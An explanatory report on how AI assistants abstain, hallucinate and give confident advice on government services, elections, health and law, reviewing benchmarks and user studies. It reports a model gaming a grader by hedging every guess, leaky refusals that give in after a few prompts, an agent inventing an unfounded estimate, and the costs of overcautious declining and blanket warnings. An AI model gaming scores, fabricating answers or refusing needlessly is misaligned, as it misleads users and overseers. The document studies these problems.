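Memorised questions can raise or lower a model's score. If the training data include a factual test such as SimpleQA, which anyone can download, a model may score well on it without being able to answer many other questions about the subject. On the shortened mathematics problems, memorisation could lower the score, because a model that has memorised a famous problem might fill in the missing numbers and give the original answer, which the test would count as a failure to abstain.

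Artificial Analysis tries to limit memorisation by keeping most of its questions private. It released 10% of the original set so that developers could test their own models. When it launched the new version, it compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the average was 0.2 points lower on the public questions. If many developers had trained on those questions, the public scores should have been higher. One or two models could still have memorised the answers without noticeably changing the average.

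### Answers that are neither definite nor abstentions

Assistants often give an answer while expressing doubt about it, which is hard to grade as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The instructions for the AA-Omniscience grader include a question about who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The right answer is Carl Ginet. A reply that the model doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, counts as not attempted.

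That reply is more useful than a plain "I don't know" because it gives the reader two names to check, but it gets the same score, and would even if both names were wrong. A model could therefore start every reply by saying it does not know and then guess. This would keep wrong guesses from raising its hallucination rate, though it would also get no credit for right answers.

AbstentionBench also counts a reply as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty. If a reply to an unanswerable question warns the reader and then gives an invented answer, it might be scored as a success, depending on how the judge reads it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions is a deliberate simplification, and they would like tests to account for phrases such as "I would guess".

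Asking for a numerical confidence avoids the need to interpret such phrases, but it measures calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. On the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, the gap between the two was over 70 percentage points for most models. Kalai and colleagues object that a model could answer every question wrongly and still be perfectly calibrated by stating 0% confidence each time. They think it may often be better to withhold such answers, especially from people who ignore warnings about low confidence.

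## Confident advice and the people who receive it

People ask AI assistants about symptoms, debts, benefits and court cases, and some of them act on the replies. In tests on such questions in 2025 and 2026, assistants rarely abstained. Many of their answers were sound, but a substantial minority contained errors, some serious enough that a person could lose money or their vote.

### Government services, elections and news

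For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), Majithia, Shinde and colleagues generated 22,066 questions and answers from the UK government's website, gov.uk, on subjects such as benefits, tax and immigration. They tested seven models on 7,355 of the questions and four ChatGPT models on a sample of 500. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models abstained on 0% to 1.4% of the questions. Most of these figures are too small to mean much, because the program that detected abstentions mistakenly flagged about 0.7% of ordinary answers.

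Every question in the benchmark has an answer on gov.uk, so a perfect model would never abstain. The benchmark scores each answer from 0 to 1, based on how many of its claims the reference answer supports and how much of the reference answer it covers. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but an average of 0.81, so a minority of very bad answers must have pulled the average down. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes one answer that wrongly treated applicants as ineligible if they received other benefits for the child.

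Even these scores may be too high. Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers contained about 17 more claims on average than the reference answers, and a short reference answer can hardly support so many extra claims. Yet Haiku's median score implies that the grader, a small Llama model, found support for at least 86% of the claims in a typical answer.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a 2026 benchmark in which the British fact-checking charity asked leading assistants the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Fact-checkers judged the answers on accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no assistant repeated the main misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. However, some assistants presented outdated rules as current, and several gave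 a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations.

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the Dewey Square Group tested seven assistants and AI search tools on voters' questions for a nonprofit. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises an NPR investigation, reports that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong answers about a third of the time and ChatGPT about a tenth. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the study used the programming interface rather than the website. The nonprofit said it had compared the two and found similar answers.

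NPR also asked five assistants which candidates to vote for. All five declined at first, but four produced lists of candidates after two or three more prompts, such as one saying the voter was in a hurry. The nonprofit's researchers call such replies "leaky refusals". A test that records only the first reply would count these refusals as successful abstentions.

Reported error rates depend heavily on what counts as an error. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* found at least one factual error in about 30% of replies. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by European broadcasters and their partners in 18 countries, also assessed sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact. By that broader standard, about 45% of answers had a significant problem, according to Popular Information. These figures don't show that assistants are worse at news than at voting rules.

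### Health and law

Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reports that a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in one test of medical questions were "highly problematic". Assistants also seldom admit that the science is uncertain. McNeil (2026), in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, writes that they almost never answer "we don't know" to everyday health questions, such as whether magnesium helps with sleep. McNeil founded Metafact, a service for weighing health evidence, and so has an interest in that conclusion.

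OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) grades models' replies in 5,000 health conversations, using criteria written by 262 physicians. In some conversations, the user has left out details that a good reply needs, and a model earns points for asking for them. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 60% overall. Models tended to do worse on conversations with missing details than on those that called for an emergency referral.

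*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on three-turn conversations based on 65 American cases in which a court had ruled on whether someone without a licence had practised law. Of the 26,910 replies classified, 58.4% gave legal advice, meaning that they applied the law to the user's own situation instead of describing it in general. Newer models gave legal advice more often.

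Confident advice isn't necessarily wrong, and a model may withhold it because of company policy rather than a lack of knowledge. In its 2023 guidelines, Anthropic told its models to avoid appearing to give specific legal advice, and it dropped that instruction in its 2026 guidelines. Claude Fable 5, from 2026, gave advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025. The two models differ in other ways, so the guidelines may not explain the whole gap.

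Four attorneys each read ten conversations in their own field to judge the quality of the replies. They found some helpful elements, such as lists of resources, but also serious mistakes. One reply advised a person with an injury claim to threaten to complain to the insurance regulator, which an attorney said may count as extortion. Other replies listed too few documents for an immigration application, which could lead officials to deny it. The attorneys complained most often that the models did not ask for facts they needed. In conversations about car accidents, for example, the models did not ask about neurological injuries, even though clients tend to mention only broken bones.

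### Why advice is hard to grade

Unlike the answer to a factual question, good advice depends on who is asking. The British consumer group Which? found that Copilot told people they were always entitled to a full refund if a flight was cancelled or delayed, which is true only in some circumstances. ChatGPT said that travel insurance was mandatory for visits to Schengen countries, but that rule applies to people who travel on a visa, which UK residents don't need. A grader has to know who is asking before marking either answer.

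A single mistake can also ruin advice that is otherwise correct. If a reply has ten steps, and each independently has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. A benchmark that counts claims would score such replies at 98% on average, but nearly one person in five would get at least one wrong step. How much that matters depends on the step. In the study of voting questions, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so someone who followed the rest of the instructions perfectly could still have lost their vote.

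People also leave out facts without realising that they matter. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LexPilot* with 16 students, half of them studying law. Each student read the facts of 50 Chinese civil cases, with two minutes for each case, and wrote to a legal assistant about each one from memory, as if they were the person suing. Legal experts had identified two decisive details in each case. The law students included 86.6% of these details, while the other students included 68.1% in messages that were almost as long. Of the 400 messages from students without legal training, 176 (44%) lacked at least one decisive detail.

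Zhang, Li and colleagues then gave the incomplete messages to three models and had another model sort the replies.

| Reply to an incomplete message | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the information is insufficient | 7.3% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| Gives general advice that covers the different possibilities | 31.7% | 34.7% | 27.4% |
| Gives general advice that ignores the gap | 19.7% | 25.1% | 32.0% |
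| Predicts the outcome | 41.3% | 34.4% | 36.3% |

The researchers stress that the models rarely said information was missing. But advice that covers the different possibilities is often just as suitable, and counting it raises the share of suitable replies to between 32% and 41%. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 most often replied by predicting the outcome. In one example, a farmer had signed a document after a dispute with a neighbour, who later took 500 bundles of the farmer's cornstalks. Kimi K2.5 replied that the farmer could "absolutely" sue for the loss, without asking what was in the document, which might have given the neighbour the cornstalks.

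### When a question beats an answer

A clarifying question can be better than answering or declining, but only if the model asks for the right information. To measure the benefit, Zhang, Li and colleagues wrote two versions of a consultation for each of 432 real judgments, one complete and one without the decisive facts. Models predicted whether the court had supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. The score measures agreement with the court, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Confusing support with dismissal lowers it most.

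| Model | Incomplete account, no questions | Model asks its own questions | Questions recover the decisive facts | Questions miss them | Complete account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.557 | 0.386 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.532 | 0.373 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.488 | 0.303 | 0.592 |

Asking questions recovered 26% to 40% of what these models had lost because facts were missing. Poorly chosen questions made their predictions worse than if they had asked nothing. Eight of the ten models in the study improved when they could ask questions, and two got slightly worse. In 26% of cases, even Claude Opus 5, the best at asking, failed in two attempts to produce a relevant question that the user could answer.

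Real conversations may go less well, because the user in this test was another model, instructed to answer relevant questions from the facts of the case. A person may misunderstand a question, forget a date or hide an embarrassing fact. People also describe their problems in misleading ways. *DLawBench* (2026), another test of legal consultation, found that models may adopt a client's misunderstanding of the law and present it as a professional conclusion. Escher and colleagues' attorneys saw a similar problem when users asked how to stop a forced sale of their home. The models suggested ways to halt the sale, such as filing for bankruptcy, without finding out whether the person could afford to keep the house or would do better to sell it.

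An assistant's questions can also put users at risk. One model offered to fill out an immigration form and asked about overstayed visas and arrests. A lawyer would have to keep the answers confidential, but a conversation with an assistant has no such protection. An assistant should therefore ask only for details that would change its advice.

### What people do with the answers

According to Briefly's *Brits believe the bots even though they spout nonsense*, a Which? survey of over 4,000 UK adults found that 47% of those who searched the web with AI trusted the information to a "great" or "reasonable" extent. Among frequent users, the figure was 65%.

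In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own confidence, people estimated its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

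The same preference may affect how people judge professional advice. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), evaluators scored a human expert's advice on a consumer dispute lower, on average, than that of every AI model. They praised the expert's empathy and practicality, and the paper suggests that the lower score may reflect a more concise style. The models are now old, but the result is a reason to be cautious about any test in which people simply rate advice.

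When an AI assistant expresses doubt, people can become less likely to follow its wrong answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When it expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. Their answers also became more accurate, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

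A model that gives the right answer when working alone may still fail to help the people who use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to assess medical scenarios. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source that person would normally use. The table compares the models working alone with people who used them.

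| Task | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Choosing what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better on either task than people who used their normal sources. Some gave the model incomplete information, and some did not use a correct suggestion it made. A model's accuracy on complete descriptions is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help a patient. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but greater accuracy alone would not solve either problem.

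### Who is responsible for wrong advice

In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's advice. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and ordered it to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The law is less clear for general assistants that don't represent a particular company. In *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, an American insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence by advising a claimant and drafting dozens of court filings. Escher and colleagues report that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool and not a person. They also note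 that people who rely on advice from someone without a licence usually can't sue for legal malpractice.

Wrong answers can also reach people who never chose to consult an assistant. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that had to ask a colleague's permission to delete software repositories. When the colleague asked a question that the agent's instructions didn't cover, the agent replied "1-2 weeks", an estimate with no basis in the information it had.

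### The costs of declining

The Open Data Institute, which helped create the gov.uk benchmark, argues that no advice is better than bad advice on government services. Whether this is true depends on what people do when an assistant declines to answer.

Chow's rule, which sets the confidence an assistant needs before it answers, treats declining as worth zero points. But suppose a person who gets no answer turns to another source, which is right with a probability *q*. If a wrong answer costs *L* points wherever it comes from, the expected scores are:

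answer: *p* − *L*(1 − *p*); decline: *q* − *L*(1 − *q*)

Answering is better when *p* is greater than *q*, however large *L* is. If the assistant is right 80% of the time and the person would otherwise rely on a forum that is right 60% of the time, declining doubles the risk of a wrong answer from 20% to 40%. If the person would otherwise phone an election office that is right 99% of the time, declining is better even when the assistant is right 95% of the time. The formula leaves out the cost of the other source, such as a lawyer's fee, and the possibility that the person gives up.

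When one assistant declines a question, the only effect may be that another assistant answers it. Escher and colleagues cite earlier research in which people without legal training often didn't check a chatbot's legal information, or checked it with another chatbot. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* found that, before the 2024 UK election, Google's Gemini often declined questions about the election while ChatGPT-4o generally answered them. Someone whose question Gemini declined could easily have asked ChatGPT instead.

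Many people also can't afford a lawyer, so an assistant that only tells them to consult one may leave them with no help. But attorneys working with Escher and colleagues worried that an assistant's readiness to draft documents would discourage people from seeking expert help available to them. The audit did not follow real users, so it can't show which effect is larger.

Adding a warning to every answer is a poor compromise. In the same audit, 81% of replies recommended a lawyer or legal aid organisation, and 58.4% gave legal advice, so at least 39% did both. Readers learn little from a recommendation that appears in four out of five replies about whether a particular reply is reliable, and they may start skipping it. The recommendations also became less common as conversations went on. The typical model's rate fell by 12.6 percentage points between the first reply and the second, although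 the user's legal problem was just as serious.

### What a useful abstention contains

A bare "I don't know" protects people from a wrong answer but gives them nothing to act on. A more useful reply to the farmer would explain that the claim may depend on the document from the earlier dispute, and ask whether it mentions the cornstalks. It could add that the claim would probably fail if the document gave the cornstalks to the neighbour, and would be stronger if it didn't.

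If the person can't supply the missing fact, the reply should name a source that can. A voter needs the local election office's contact details and a reminder to check before the earliest date registration might close. For the dog owner who left out the animal's weight, the assistant need only ask for it and calculate the dose. If the dog has already had a wrong dose, the owner should call the vet.

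The reply should also make clear which parts are certain. A person with an immigration problem may need to know immediately that a deadline exists, even if the assistant can't work out the date. If the assistant withholds everything because it doesn't know the date, the person could miss the deadline. People respond more to doubt expressed in the first person, so "I'm not sure which deadline applies to you" is likely to work better than a general notice that AI can make mistakes.
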